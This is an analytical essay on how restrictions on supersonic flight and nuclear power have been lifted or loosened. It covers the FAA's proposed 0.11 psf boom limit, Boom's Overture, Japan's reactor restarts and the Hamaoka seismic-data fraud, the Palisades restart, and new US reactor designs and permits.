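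None of this shows whether the X-59 is quiet. On the 12 June flight, the sonic boom of an accompanying F-15 masked the sound NASA wanted to study (GeekRadar, *NASA now owns the X-59*, 2026). NASA took over the aircraft from its builder, Lockheed Martin, in November 2026. The programme is now moving towards acoustic validation, in which NASA will measure whether the sound matches the design (Ryan, *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft*, 2026). NASA must do this before it can fly the aircraft over towns and ask people what they heard and how much it bothered them.

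### From a speed limit to a pressure limit

The FAA's proposal would let a civil aircraft fly faster than Mach 1 over the United States on three conditions. The overpressure at the surface must not exceed 0.11 psf. The operator must show the FAA, by measurement, modelling or another method it approves, that it can meet that limit. The operator must also follow any further conditions the FAA attaches. Once approved, an operator could fly any route without asking again and could choose its own way of meeting the limit. The proposed rule is performance-based, whereas the 1973 rule banned supersonic flight regardless of how loud it was.

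The limit is about one-eighteenth of Concorde's 1.94 psf. In decibels, the difference in pressure is

20 × log₁₀(1.94 ÷ 0.11) ≈ 25

On paper, the harm per flight would fall a great deal, but this compares an aircraft at Mach 2 with one at about Mach 1.15. Most of the improvement comes from flying more slowly. Concorde could also have kept its boom off the ground at Mach 1.15 in suitable weather, and the fighter NASA used in 2012 was a 1970s design. Shaping, if it works, would be a real advance in the aircraft because it would allow quiet flight at much higher speeds, but nobody has yet demonstrated that on the ground below an X-59.

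The FAA took the 0.11 psf figure from NASA's Mach cutoff flights and from a 1980 study of Concorde's secondary booms, the faint ones that reach the ground after bouncing off the surface or bending back from the upper atmosphere. In those data, 0.11 psf separated flights whose boom stayed off the ground from flights whose boom reached it. The FAA chose this approach because it still lacks the data to determine what level of boom people will tolerate. It gave much the same reason for the ban in 1973, so 53 years of restraint did not produce the data that would have allowed a better rule.

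NASA is still preparing to make that measurement with the X-59, so the proposal has come before the community tests that should have informed it. This may not matter much for flights at Mach cutoff, since the FAA has set a limit at which it expects people to hear at most a rumble. As a further caution, booms from shaped aircraft would remain illegal above 0.11 psf until there is more research, however soft they sound. The permanent standard is more worrying. An executive order of June 2025 requires the FAA to complete it by June 2027 and to take account of what communities find acceptable, but NASA expects to be flying the X-59 for several more years. If the FAA meets its deadline, it will probably have to write the permanent rule without most of the evidence too.

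Critics also object to what the FAA would measure. The limit would apply to overpressure, not to decibels or annoyance, according to Aerospace America, the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Dan Rutherford of the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), an environmental research group, says a UN expert group abandoned overpressure in 2014 because it is a poor guide to how much a boom disturbs people, Huxiu reports. It does seem a poor guide, because two booms with the same overpressure can sound quite different if the pressure rises abruptly in one and gradually in the other. An aircraft shaped to make the pressure rise gradually could therefore meet NASA's loudness target and still break the FAA's limit. A limit on loudness would better reflect how much a boom disturbs people.

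The FAA's proposal also leaves out "focus booms", which are louder than ordinary sonic booms and can form when an aircraft accelerates or turns sharply at supersonic speed, causing its shocks to converge. The FAA does not propose to regulate them because they are brief and affect a small area, and it expects airlines to manage them with gentler manoeuvres. People who live under the places where airliners routinely speed up might want firmer protection.

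The House of Representatives has passed its own bill, the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act, according to Tech Times' *NASA X-59 Supersonic Flight Imminent as Congress Moves to Lift 53-Year Ban* (2026). Huxiu describes the bill as stricter than the FAA's proposal because it would allow no boom to reach the ground. ICAO does not expect to finish an international standard for booms before 2031, and the FAA decided not to wait for it. The public had until 17 August 2026 to comment on the FAA's proposal. The agency's target for the final version is mid-2027, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026). It had not issued one by early December 2026, so airlines still can't fly at supersonic speeds over US land.

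On balance, the proposed rule is better than the ban because it limits something close to the harm and gives manufacturers a reason to build quieter aircraft. But its number describes only one flight technique and its unit is doubtful, so the type of rule is more of an improvement than its details.

### Orders, but no airliner

Boom's planned supersonic airliner, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers over the ocean at Mach 1.7, or about 1,100 mph. United Airlines agreed in 2021 to buy 15, with options on 35 more. American Airlines followed in 2022 with 20 and options on 40, and Japan Airlines has options on 20. The total of 130 is about nine times the number of Concordes that airlines flew, but only 35 are purchases, and even those depend on Boom delivering what it promised. The other 95 are options, which are cheap and seem to be weak evidence of a backlog. Concorde's makers collected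 more than 70 options in the 1960s, and almost all of them lapsed.

Boom's supersonic airliner, Overture, does not yet have an engine. Boom decided in 2022 to develop its own after Rolls-Royce withdrew. The industry had not designed an engine for a supersonic airliner since Concorde's. Boom's engineers first ran a prototype's core, the part that compresses air, burns fuel and drives the rest of the engine, in November 2026, according to Aviation Week's *Boom Fires Up First Superpower Engine Core Prototype* (2026). The core started on the second attempt and ran briefly, according to InternetUA's *Надзвукові пасажирські польоти можуть повернутися* (2026).

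Boom plans to sell the same core first in a 42-megawatt gas turbine that generates electricity for AI data centres, and later in its airliner (Kardoudi, 2026, *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*). Turbine sales could help to pay for the aircraft, and thousands of hours of use on the ground would expose faults in the core before it carries passengers. But turbines may also become the better business, in which case Boom's investors could reasonably ask why the company should build an airliner at all.

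In 2017 Boom aimed to carry passengers by 2023, and its target is now 2029. EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026) reports that Scott Kirby, the chief executive of United, expects Boom to miss this date too. He said in an interview released in October 2026 that it is "going to take longer", but gave no new date. His forecast is more informative than Boom's own schedule because United was the company's first American customer.

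The FAA also expects few applications at first. In its economic analysis, it assumes that nobody will apply for approval in the first two years after the rule takes effect and that five operators will apply in the third. It counts two manufacturers actively developing supersonic passenger aircraft, and it does not expect an application to certify an airliner until it has set noise limits for take-off and landing.

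There has been no catch-up growth so far. Repeal is not complete, and growth could still come in the 2030s, but there would be years of warning because certification is slow and factories can build only a limited number of aircraft. The law would also still prevent most of the gain in speed over land. Under the proposed limit, Overture would have to slow from about 1,100 mph to about 760 mph whenever it crossed from sea to land.

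The subsonic airliners that compete with supersonic aircraft also improved during the ban. New ones burn roughly half as much fuel per passenger as those of the late 1960s, largely because their engines move a lot of air slowly through a wide fan. A wide fan causes too much drag at Mach 1.7, so supersonic aircraft gain much less from this progress. A supersonic ticket may therefore be harder to sell now than it was in 1973.

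### Fuel, climate and airport noise

A quieter boom would not reduce the other harms of supersonic flight. The ICCT estimated in 2018 that new supersonic airliners would burn five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as subsonic aircraft on similar routes. The manufacturer Boom replies that its Overture airliner will not use afterburners, which inject extra fuel into the exhaust and made Concorde loud and fuel-hungry. It also argues that the fair comparison is with business class, where each passenger takes up the space of several economy seats. That comparison narrows the gap because business class is itself an unusually wasteful way to fly.

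Boom's main answer is that Overture will be able to run entirely on sustainable aviation fuel, made from waste, plants or captured carbon. Such fuel is scarce, making up less than one percent of what airlines burn. Any gallon a supersonic aircraft burns is unavailable to a subsonic one, which would carry passengers several times as far on it. Using the fuel in supersonic aircraft therefore does little for the climate unless it leads producers to make more than they otherwise would.

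Overture would also cruise at up to 60,000 feet, in the stratosphere, where water vapour warms the climate for longer than it does at lower altitudes and nitrogen oxides can damage the ozone layer. Scientists raised the ozone concern in 1971, during the fight over the American supersonic airliner. A low-sulphur fuel or a cleaner burner would reduce some emissions, but changing the fuel would not eliminate the water vapour.

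The best reply is that the fleet would be small, since even 130 Overtures would be a tiny part of a world fleet of more than 25,000 airliners. This is reasonable for the next decade, but it is an odd argument for supporters of supersonic travel to rely on because it only holds if supersonic travel remains rare. The FAA has a similar difficulty, because it counts the growth of a supersonic industry as the main benefit of its proposal but also states that it does not anticipate any environmental impacts. That statement allows it to skip a full environmental assessment.

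Supersonic aircraft are loud near airports because the narrow, fast jets of exhaust that suit supersonic flight are noisy at take-off. When the FAA regulated Concorde in 1978, it set weaker noise limits than those for new subsonic aircraft because Concorde could not meet the stricter ones. Boom says Overture will meet the limits that apply to new subsonic airliners. Since 2008, FAA policy has been that future supersonic aircraft should meet the subsonic limits, and in February 2025 an ICAO committee endorsed an international standard for take-off and landing noise. The FAA planned to propose its own version by the end of 2026. *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Beveridge & Diamond, predicts that environmental and noise groups will oppose the current proposal and notes that the FAA must complete further rules before airlines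 can operate fully. The airport noise rules do seem better than in Concorde's day, since officials are setting the limits before anyone has built the aircraft.

### Whether the ban caused any of this

The ban arguably encouraged work on quieter supersonic aircraft. Without it, manufacturers would have had little reason to care about the boom, because the people who hear it are not the people who buy the tickets. The ban made a quiet boom a condition of access to the largest air travel market in the world, and NASA built the X-59 largely to supply the evidence for lifting it. Even if nothing came of the research, the ban had the benefit of sparing Americans five decades of whatever noise the few supersonic airliners that might have existed would have made.

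A noise limit would have spared people on the ground the same noise as the ban, and it would have rewarded any company that found a way to meet it. The FAA has had such a rule for flights over the sea since 1978. It lets supersonic aircraft approach and leave the United States if the crew have, and follow, the information needed to keep booms from reaching American soil. This is easier than keeping booms from reaching the ground during flight over land, because a pilot can slow down far enough from the coast. But the FAA could have set the same condition for the interior and let companies prove they could meet it. Few could have done so in the 1970s, but by 2012, when NASA recorded its Mach cutoff flights, the main obstacle was the law.

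The ban seems to have been reasonable when the FAA adopted it but to have lasted perhaps ten or twenty years too long. It gave NASA a reason to study quiet booms but set no deadline. The FAA said in 1973 that it did not know how much boom people would accept. The obvious next step was to build a quiet aircraft and find out, but NASA did not sign the contract for one, the X-59, until 2018.

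## Existing reactors switched back on in Japan and the United States

Japan has been switching nuclear reactors back on since 2015. Of all restrained technologies, idle reactors should be the most able to come back all at once, because the utilities already own them and each needs only fuel, staff and permission to produce as much electricity as before.

In March 2011 Japan had 54 reactors, which supplied about 30 percent of its electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Utilities had to stop each reactor for routine inspections, and after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant that month they could not get agreement to restart them, although no law banned the reactors. The last one stopped in May 2012. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), the independent regulator that Japan set up in September 2012,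 two reactors at the Ohi plant ran again until September 2013, and Japan then had no nuclear power until August 2015, when a reactor at the Sendai plant became the first to restart under new rules.

### What a plant must now add

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the material in its fuel is still decaying, so pumps have to keep cooling it. At Fukushima Daiichi, the earthquake cut the power lines into the plant. The tsunami then disabled several layers of protection at once by flooding the backup generators, batteries, switchboards and seawater pumps. Without cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted and gave off hydrogen, which leaked into the buildings and exploded.

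Japan's old rules required operators to show that a single failure would not damage the core. They left anything worse to the operators' discretion, and the regulator had no legal power to impose new standards on existing plants. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Enforcement of the New Regulatory Requirements for Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* (2013) describes the changes made that July.

| | Before | Since July 2013 |
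|---|---|---|
| Power lines from the grid | Two, not necessarily independent | Two independent lines to different substations |
| Backup generators | Two fixed | Three fixed and two mobile, with fuel for seven days |
| Batteries | One system lasting 30 minutes | Three systems lasting 24 hours each, one of them mobile |
| Measures against a meltdown | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Deliberate aircraft crash | No requirement | Mobile equipment kept in scattered places, and a separate backup facility |
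| New standards for old plants | Regulator could not impose them | Regulator can impose them |

Each plant must also plan for a tsunami larger than any on record at its site, with seawalls and watertight doors that would survive the earthquake before it. Operators must survey volcanoes within 160 kilometres. They may not put important buildings on a fault that could have moved in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years. Where the evidence from that period is unclear, they must look back 400,000 years.

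If cooling still fails, operators need ways to pump in water from outside and to release pressure before the containment, the strong shell around the reactor, gives way. A filtered vent lets the steam out but traps most of the radioactive material. The aircraft-crash facility must hold the equipment to keep the containment intact, and it must be either about 100 metres or more from the reactor building or in a building strong enough to survive the impact.

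Many of these rules are performance-based, so operators choose how to meet them. In the accident scenario they must analyse, the release of caesium-137 has to stay below 100 terabecquerels, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Convention on Nuclear Safety National Report of Japan* (2025). That is roughly a hundredth of what Fukushima Daiichi released.

Japan's restarted reactors have the same basic design as before. Takahama 1, for example, entered service in 1974 and still runs today, but its owner has added walls, pumps, generators and procedures around it. New reactor designs are meant to remove some of the dangers that these additions guard against. So Japan is a fairly clean test of whether better rules can make an old technology safer.

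### Fifteen restarts in eleven years

Japanese utilities restarted 15 reactors between August 2015 and late 2026, or about 1.3 a year. The most they restarted in any year was four, in 2018. Japan once added new reactors at about the same rate, bringing 57 commercial reactors into service between 1966 and 2009.

Utilities have permanently given up 21 of the 54 reactors, including all six at Fukushima Daiichi, often because an old or small unit would not have earned back the cost of the upgrades. Fewer than half of the remaining 33 have restarted. The government wants nuclear power to supply about 20 percent of electricity in 2040. Before the accident it had planned for about half by 2030, so even meeting the new target would leave Japan far below the old trend.

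The reviews account for much of the delay. By March 2025 the NRA had received applications for 27 reactors and approved 17, after holding around a hundred formal review meetings a year. Approval does not guarantee that a reactor will run, because utilities also seek the agreement of local governments, and courts have several times ordered approved reactors to stop.

In November 2024 the NRA refused a restart application for the first time, for the Tsuruga 2 reactor. The owner, Japan Atomic Power, could not rule out that a fault on the site connected with a fracture zone directly beneath the reactor building. The rules put the burden of proof on the company, so the NRA did not have to prove that the fault was dangerous. Japan Atomic Power had also damaged its case in 2020, when the NRA found that it had rewritten descriptions of its drilling samples.

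Restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the largest nuclear plant in the world, was a harder decision because the plant belongs to Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), the operator of Fukushima Daiichi. The NRA approved two of its reactors in 2017. In September 2020, an employee entered the plant using somebody else's identity card, and a few months later the NRA learned that equipment for keeping intruders out was partly broken. The agency spent 4,268 hours on extra inspections before it accepted, in December 2023, that TEPCO had improved. Reactor 6 restarted in January 2026, more than eight years after its approval.

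Japan's government let reactors restart only one at a time, after each had passed its own review, even though the country had idle capacity and was paying heavily for imported fuel.

### Whether the restarted reactors are safer

Engineers usually express the risk of a meltdown as a core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that a reactor's fuel overheats and is damaged. There is no sound figure from before the upgrades to compare with later ones, because Japanese operators had not carried out a risk assessment that covered earthquakes, tsunamis, fires, volcanoes and landslides together. Low estimates from those years are low mostly because they left out hazards.

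The operating record looks good but is too short. Counting from each restart and leaving out long court-ordered stops, the 15 reactors have about 100 reactor-years between them without a serious accident. The old fleet had one such accident in about 1,500 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of getting through another 100 without one is

e^(−100/1,500) ≈ 0.94

A fleet that was no safer than the old one would therefore have had a 94 percent chance of the same clean record.

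Smaller incidents happen more often, so they are a little more informative. From April 2022 to March 2025, operators of restarted reactors reported six incidents to the NRA. Three involved flaws in heat-exchanger tubes at Takahama. The others were an automatic shutdown, a steam leak, and a tiny hole in a seawater pipe at Mihama. The NRA rated all six at zero on the international scale, on which Fukushima was a seven. They look like ordinary wear in machines from the 1970s and 1980s, and wear was not the main focus of the 2013 rules.

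The engineering is probably the best evidence that the reactors came back safer. Generators are on high ground, batteries last a day instead of half an hour, and staff have practised the connections, so the events of 2011 seem unlikely to repeat in the same order. It is less clear how much the upgrades would help in an accident nobody has thought of.

Restarts do not solve the problem of spent fuel, and more of them will fill the plants' cooling pools sooner. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, reports that the pools at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and two other plants will be full in five years and that Japan has no workable plan for permanent disposal.

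### The falsified earthquake data at Hamaoka

All of a reactor's earthquake protection depends on an estimate of how hard the ground could shake. In January 2026 Chubu Electric admitted that it might have manipulated that estimate for two reactors at its Hamaoka plant, which is in an area where geologists expect a very large earthquake.

An operator can simulate the same earthquake in many ways, each giving a somewhat different pattern of shaking. Chubu told the NRA that it had produced 20 patterns and used the one closest to the average. But according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), Chubu employees first picked the pattern they wanted and then chose 19 others that made it look average. A committee of outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and found improper practices in at least 208. It did not have enough material to judge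 the other 17, Xinhua later reported.

The committee thought that staff had felt under pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart. This suggests that strict rules can encourage cheating, because a company has more reason to cheat when it has more to lose by failing a review. But the committee dated the start of the cheating to 2012 at the latest, a year before the rules came into force. Kyodo's *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026) quotes a source who traced it to a 2009 earthquake that shook another Hamaoka reactor beyond its design limits.

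The new system can hardly be credited with catching the fraud. Chubu applied for the restarts in 2014 and 2015, and the NRA's experts reviewed the applications for years without noticing it. Employees warned their managers in 2019 and 2021, but the managers dismissed the warnings. The NRA found out only after a whistleblower contacted it in February 2025.

The rules did prevent the fraud from doing any harm, though. Neither reactor had run since 2011, because a reactor stays off until its owner has shown that it meets the standard. Under the old system, both could have kept running on bad data during the dispute. Chubu has since withdrawn both applications, and its president and chairman have resigned. Japanese media reported on 1 December 2026 that the NRA's staff had put the case in the most serious of four categories. The authorities will probably penalise Chubu by the end of the year.

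The scandal is more troubling for the reactors that did restart, because the NRA also relied on their owners' calculations when it approved them, and its review of Hamaoka suggests that it can miss a determined fraud. The rules are much better than before 2011, but the checking seems to have improved less.

The rules have also loosened in places. Operators at first had until July 2018 to build the aircraft-crash facilities. The NRA later gave each plant five years from the approval of its construction plan, and in April 2026 it agreed to start the five years only when the reactor begins operating, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Rule on N-Plant Antiterror Facility Deadline* (2026). The change would let several reactors keep running, including one at Onagawa with a December deadline. Parliament kept the 60-year limit on a reactor's life but allowed utilities to exclude years of shutdown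 that were not their fault. In return, once a reactor is 30 years old, its operator must now get a plan for managing wear approved at least every ten years.

### What the shutdown cost

Utilities replaced the lost nuclear power largely with imported gas, coal and oil, and passed the cost on to their customers. In a 2019 working paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated how many people died as a result. Electricity prices rose by different amounts, up to 38 percent, because some regions had relied on nuclear power much more than others. The economists used these differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use as prices rose, and how many more died in very cold weather because they heated their homes less.

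They estimated at least 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities. These cities hold 28 percent of the population, so if the rest of the country reacted in the same way, the total would be about 4,600. The government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident. The evacuation killed far more people, most of them old or ill, and the official count for Fukushima prefecture has passed 2,300.

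The main difficulty is separating the effect of price from everything else that changed after 2011. The government was also urging people to save electricity, with targets that varied by region. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) studied these campaigns and found that they also increased deaths, mainly on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning. The paper attributes most of the fall in electricity use to the campaigns and other non-financial motives. If that is right, the campaigns may have caused some of the deaths that Neidell and colleagues attribute to prices. Its estimate is also larger, at 7,710 deaths a year according to the news site Context. Both studies find that using less electricity increased deaths, though they disagree about the season and the mechanism. The shutdown did not cause all of these deaths, since the earthquake had also knocked out other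 power stations.

Another objection is that Neidell and colleagues compared the deaths from expensive electricity with those from the accident, which no shutdown could undo. The benefit of a shutdown is the accidents it prevents. Up to 48 undamaged reactors stood idle for about three of the four years, or roughly 150 reactor-years. At the old rate of one accident per 1,500 reactor-years, the shutdown prevented about a tenth of an accident on average. If each accident leads to 2,300 deaths, that is some 230 lives saved, well below even the lower estimate of the deaths the shutdown caused.

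This calculation leaves out the risk of an accident nearer Tokyo, which could have been much worse than Fukushima, and harms other than death, such as more than 150,000 people having to leave their homes. It also leaves out deaths from air pollution caused by burning more coal and gas, which count against the shutdown. Even so, the gap is wide enough that keeping the whole fleet off for years probably caused more deaths than it prevented in that period.

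### Whether everything had to stop

The United States also tightened its rules after Fukushima, but its plants kept running. In March 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered operators to provide mobile pumps and generators, and required stronger vents on reactors of the Fukushima type. Most plants had complied by the end of 2016. The accident was therefore enough to bring about some of the same improvements without a shutdown. In Japan the accident caused both the shutdown and the new rules, so it is easy to credit the shutdown for the rules.

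Japan had more to fix, however, because its old regulator had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and few people would have trusted it to supervise upgrades at running plants. Its replacement, the NRA, wrote new standards in only ten months, under what it called strict time constraints. A shutdown of two or three years, with the best-protected plants restarting first, might have achieved most of what the longer one did.

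The shutdown gave the regulator more leverage. A company with an idle reactor loses money every day until it complies, whereas a regulator that stops a running reactor takes electricity away from people. The NRA's decisions fit this pattern. It extended the deadline for aircraft-crash facilities when reactors that were already running, or about to run, would have missed it, but it stood firm at Tsuruga, where the reactor was off.

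### Palisades, a return without new standards

Entergy closed the 805-megawatt Palisades reactor in Michigan in May 2022 because it was no longer profitable, not because anyone had restrained the technology. It sold the plant to Holtec, a company that dismantles nuclear plants. Holtec had removed the fuel within weeks, but soon afterwards it decided to restart the reactor. Demand for electricity was rising, partly because of data centres, and the federal government offered a loan of about $1.5 billion.

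The plant deteriorated during four years of idleness. In a steam generator, hot radioactive water runs through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water on the other side. A broken tube can let radioactive material out of the reactor system. Inspections in 2024 found signs of corrosion cracking in 1,163 of the more than 16,000 tubes. Critics blamed Holtec for failing to protect the tubes with the right water chemistry after the closure. Holtec chose to line damaged tubes with metal sleeves, which is much cheaper than replacing the generators.

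The NRC has no separate rules for reviving a plant that has begun decommissioning, so it used exemptions and amendments to the old licence. It approved the main ones in July 2025, and the plant returned to operating status the following month. Opponents such as Kevin Kamps of Beyond Nuclear object to this piecemeal procedure and consider the plant too worn to run safely. Alan Blind, a former engineering director at Palisades, argues that a reactor designed in the 1960s should have to meet modern standards before it restarts. His objection has some force, because Japan would have required the owner to meet them. Holtec can reply that the same licence was good enough in 2022, and that the NRC had required the post-Fukushima upgrades by then. But Holtec also wants to run the reactor for at least 30 more years, which would take it past the age of 80.

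Holtec began loading fuel at Palisades at the end of August 2026 but stopped in September when a fuel assembly tilted after the crane released it. Within two weeks, engineers designed and built a machine to retrieve it. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, then hoped for a restart by the end of November, as Carmody and Smith (2026) reported in *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away*. On 30 November the reactor had all its fuel but was still cold, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). Holtec still had to finish testing the safety systems, heat the plant up and start the chain reaction.

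Two other closed plants are also being brought back, as Larson (2026) describes in *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania will supply Microsoft, and Duane Arnold in Iowa will supply Google. Together the three would add a little over 2 percent to American nuclear capacity. Few others can be revived, because most owners of closed reactors have already taken them apart.

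## New reactor designs and the rewriting of US nuclear rules

Few closed reactors are left to revive, so American nuclear power cannot grow much unless companies build new ones. Companies have finished very few since the early 1990s, although no federal law ever banned construction.

### How much of the slump was restraint

More than a dozen states have at some point banned new nuclear plants or set conditions on building them, and several have since repealed those restrictions. California's 1976 law bars new plants until the federal government approves a permanent way to dispose of spent fuel, which it still has not done.

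After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the NRC issued no operating licences for about a year. It then required changes to control rooms, training and emergency plans, including at plants that were half built. Redoing finished work took time, and with interest rates above 10 percent, every year of delay made the plants much more expensive.

But utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors before the accident, and they later cancelled every one they had ordered after 1973. Growth in electricity use had slowed from about 7 percent a year to 2 or 3 percent after the 1973 oil crisis. Costs had also been rising since the late 1960s, partly because regulators were already tightening the rules.

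Donald Trump blames the regulator for the decline in US reactor building. According to his executive order of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), utilities completed 133 of the reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation.

This count leaves out the reactors that the NRC licensed but nobody finished. From 2007, with new federal subsidies available, utilities applied to build more than 25 reactors, and the NRC licensed 14. Utilities completed two, abandoned two in South Carolina after spending about $9 billion, and never started the other ten. Shale gas had become cheap and demand for electricity was flat. The NRC shares some of the blame, because its reviews took four years or more and market conditions worsened while companies waited.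 But if slow licensing had been the main obstacle, utilities would have built more of the 14 reactors once they had licenses.

The American slump was therefore only partly the result of restraint. Regulation made reactors more expensive and state laws closed some markets, but weak demand would probably have kept construction low anyway.

### Cooling without pumps

Supporters of new reactors argue that the designs are much safer than the old ones. Their main reason is passive safety, in which gravity and the natural circulation of water or air cool the core after a failure, without pumps or operators.

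The AP1000, a large reactor from the American company Westinghouse, is the best-known example. If the plant loses all outside power and its generators, valves open and hot water rises from the core to a heat exchanger in a big tank inside the steel containment shell. The water cools there, becomes denser and sinks back to the core. When the water in the tank boils, the steam condenses on the inside of the shell and runs back down. Air rising past the outside of the shell carries the heat away, helped by water trickling from a roof tank that needs refilling after three days. At Fukushima Daiichi, by contrast, flooding disabled the generators and switchboards that the cooling systems depended on.

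Westinghouse estimates that an AP1000 reactor has about a one in 2 million chance of core damage each year. The usual estimate for older American plants is about one in 20,000, so on paper the new design is a hundred times safer.

Engineers produce such numbers by listing the events that could start an accident, working out which combinations of failures would then damage the core, and adding up the probabilities. The total leaves out sabotage, bad construction and anything nobody thought to list. For the AP1000 it also leaves out earthquakes, which Westinghouse analysed separately without giving them a probability. A design mistake can also make the estimate wrong. After the NRC certified the AP1000, engineers found that less condensed steam would run back to the tank than they had assumed, and Westinghouse had to change how the plant collects it.

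Operating experience also gives some reason to doubt the meltdown rate estimated for older American plants. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have melted down, in three accidents. That is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the estimated rate. The comparison is a little unfair because no American regulator would have licensed Chernobyl's design, but without Chernobyl the rate is still one per 5,000 reactor-years.

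The AP1000 is still probably a real improvement. Even if its risk of a serious accident is ten times higher than estimated, it would be a tenth of the risk estimated for older plants. Its operating record is too short to confirm this yet. The six now running, four in China and two in Georgia, have had no serious accident in a combined 40 or so reactor-years, but reactors with the older plants' estimated risk would have had a 99.8 percent chance of the same record.

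### Reactors cooled by sodium or helium

The AP1000 still uses ordinary water under high pressure, as almost all American reactors do. Other designs replace the water, which removes some dangers and adds others.

TerraPower, which Bill Gates helped found, plans to build its Natrium reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. Liquid sodium cools the core. Sodium boils at about 880 °C, far above the reactor's working temperature, so it stays liquid without high pressure, and a broken pipe would not blow the coolant out. After a shutdown, air flowing around the reactor vessel removes the remaining heat. The reactor also heats a store of molten salt, which lets the plant raise its output from 345 to about 500 megawatts for a few hours when demand is high. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. A leak caused a fire at Monju, a Japanese sodium-cooled reactor, in 1995, and the reactor hardly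 ran again.

The Xe-100, from the American company X-energy, is cooled by helium gas and comes in much smaller units of 80 megawatts each. Its fuel consists of tiny uranium grains coated in layers of carbon and ceramic, with thousands packed into each graphite ball, which is about the size of a billiard ball. The coatings should hold in the radioactive material up to about 1,600 °C. The core is large for the power it produces, so heat can escape through the vessel wall before the fuel gets that hot.

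Both safety claims have some experimental support. In 1986 operators in Idaho switched off the coolant pumps of a small sodium-cooled reactor at full power, with its emergency shutdown disabled. The core heated up and expanded, which shut the reactor down. But Natrium would produce more than ten times as much heat. Gas-cooled reactors have been tested closer to full size. In 2023 operators of a Chinese plant with similar fuel balls cut the power to its two reactors, each producing about as much heat as one Xe-100, and both cooled down without help.

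Nobody has yet shown that a factory can make billions of coated fuel grains with hardly any defects, year after year, or shown how either design behaves as it ages. Earlier reactors of these types have surprised their operators. In a German reactor that used fuel balls, parts of the core ran about 200 °C hotter than engineers had calculated.

### Two reactors in Georgia and three permits

The two completed reactors in Trump's count are Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, both AP1000s. Their owners expected to spend about $14 billion and have both running by 2017. The reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, about seven years late, and cost about $35 billion, or nearly $16,000 per kilowatt.

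The builders of Vogtle started before the detailed design was complete. Suppliers with little recent nuclear experience delivered faulty parts, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. The NRC added to the delay by asking for a stronger outer building that could survive an aircraft crash, but most of the delay came from construction. The crews built the second reactor more cheaply than the first, but they had no third reactor to build next. Vogtle showed the opposite of catch-up growth, because the industry built more slowly and at higher cost than it had before it stopped building reactors.

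The NRC now issues permits faster. In November 2026 it approved construction of four Xe-100 units at a Dow chemical site in Texas (World Nuclear News, *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant*, 2026). The review took 18 months. The permit was the agency's third for building an advanced reactor that year (NRC, 2026) and the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years. In September the agency had approved a small water-cooled reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee after a 14-month review, and described it as the country's first small modular reactor (NRC, 2026). Natrium received its permit earlier in the year.

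The three permits cover six reactors with a combined capacity of about 965 megawatts, less than one of the Vogtle units. The permits allow only construction. Joule Post's *NRC Grants Xe-100 Construction Permit for 320 MW Dow Plant* (2026) notes that the Texas plant needs a separate operating licence before loading fuel. Kairos Power, another start-up, is building a small salt-cooled demonstration reactor in Tennessee under an older permit.

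Trump aims to raise nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. That would take about 11 reactors of Vogtle's size every year for 25 years. During the boom years up to 1978, the government authorised between five and six reactors a year that utilities eventually completed, and most were smaller. The Energy Department has announced financing for parts that take a long time to make, enough for ten large reactors, so some of this growth may come in the 2030s, but capacity has not jumped so far.

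Demand seems to explain the new interest at least as well as any change in the rules. Amazon, Google and Meta are backing small reactors because they want cheap, reliable electricity for AI, according to Geoff Brumfiel's NPR report *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026). Much of the private money in the start-ups comes from Silicon Valley, according to Michigan Public (2026). AI companies have replaced the customers the industry lost in the 1970s, and the industry would suffer again if they needed less power than they now expect.

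### A rulebook for reactors without water

The United States is carrying out a long-planned effort to write nuclear rules that fit the new reactor designs, while also rushing to loosen rules before a deadline. People often conflate these two changes.

The long-planned effort produced Part 53, a new section of the NRC's regulations. The existing rules were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so a company with a sodium-cooled or gas-cooled design had to request exemptions from requirements that made no sense for its reactor. In 2019, Congress told the NRC to write better rules by the end of 2027. The agency finished more than a year early, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), and the rule took effect on 29 April 2026.

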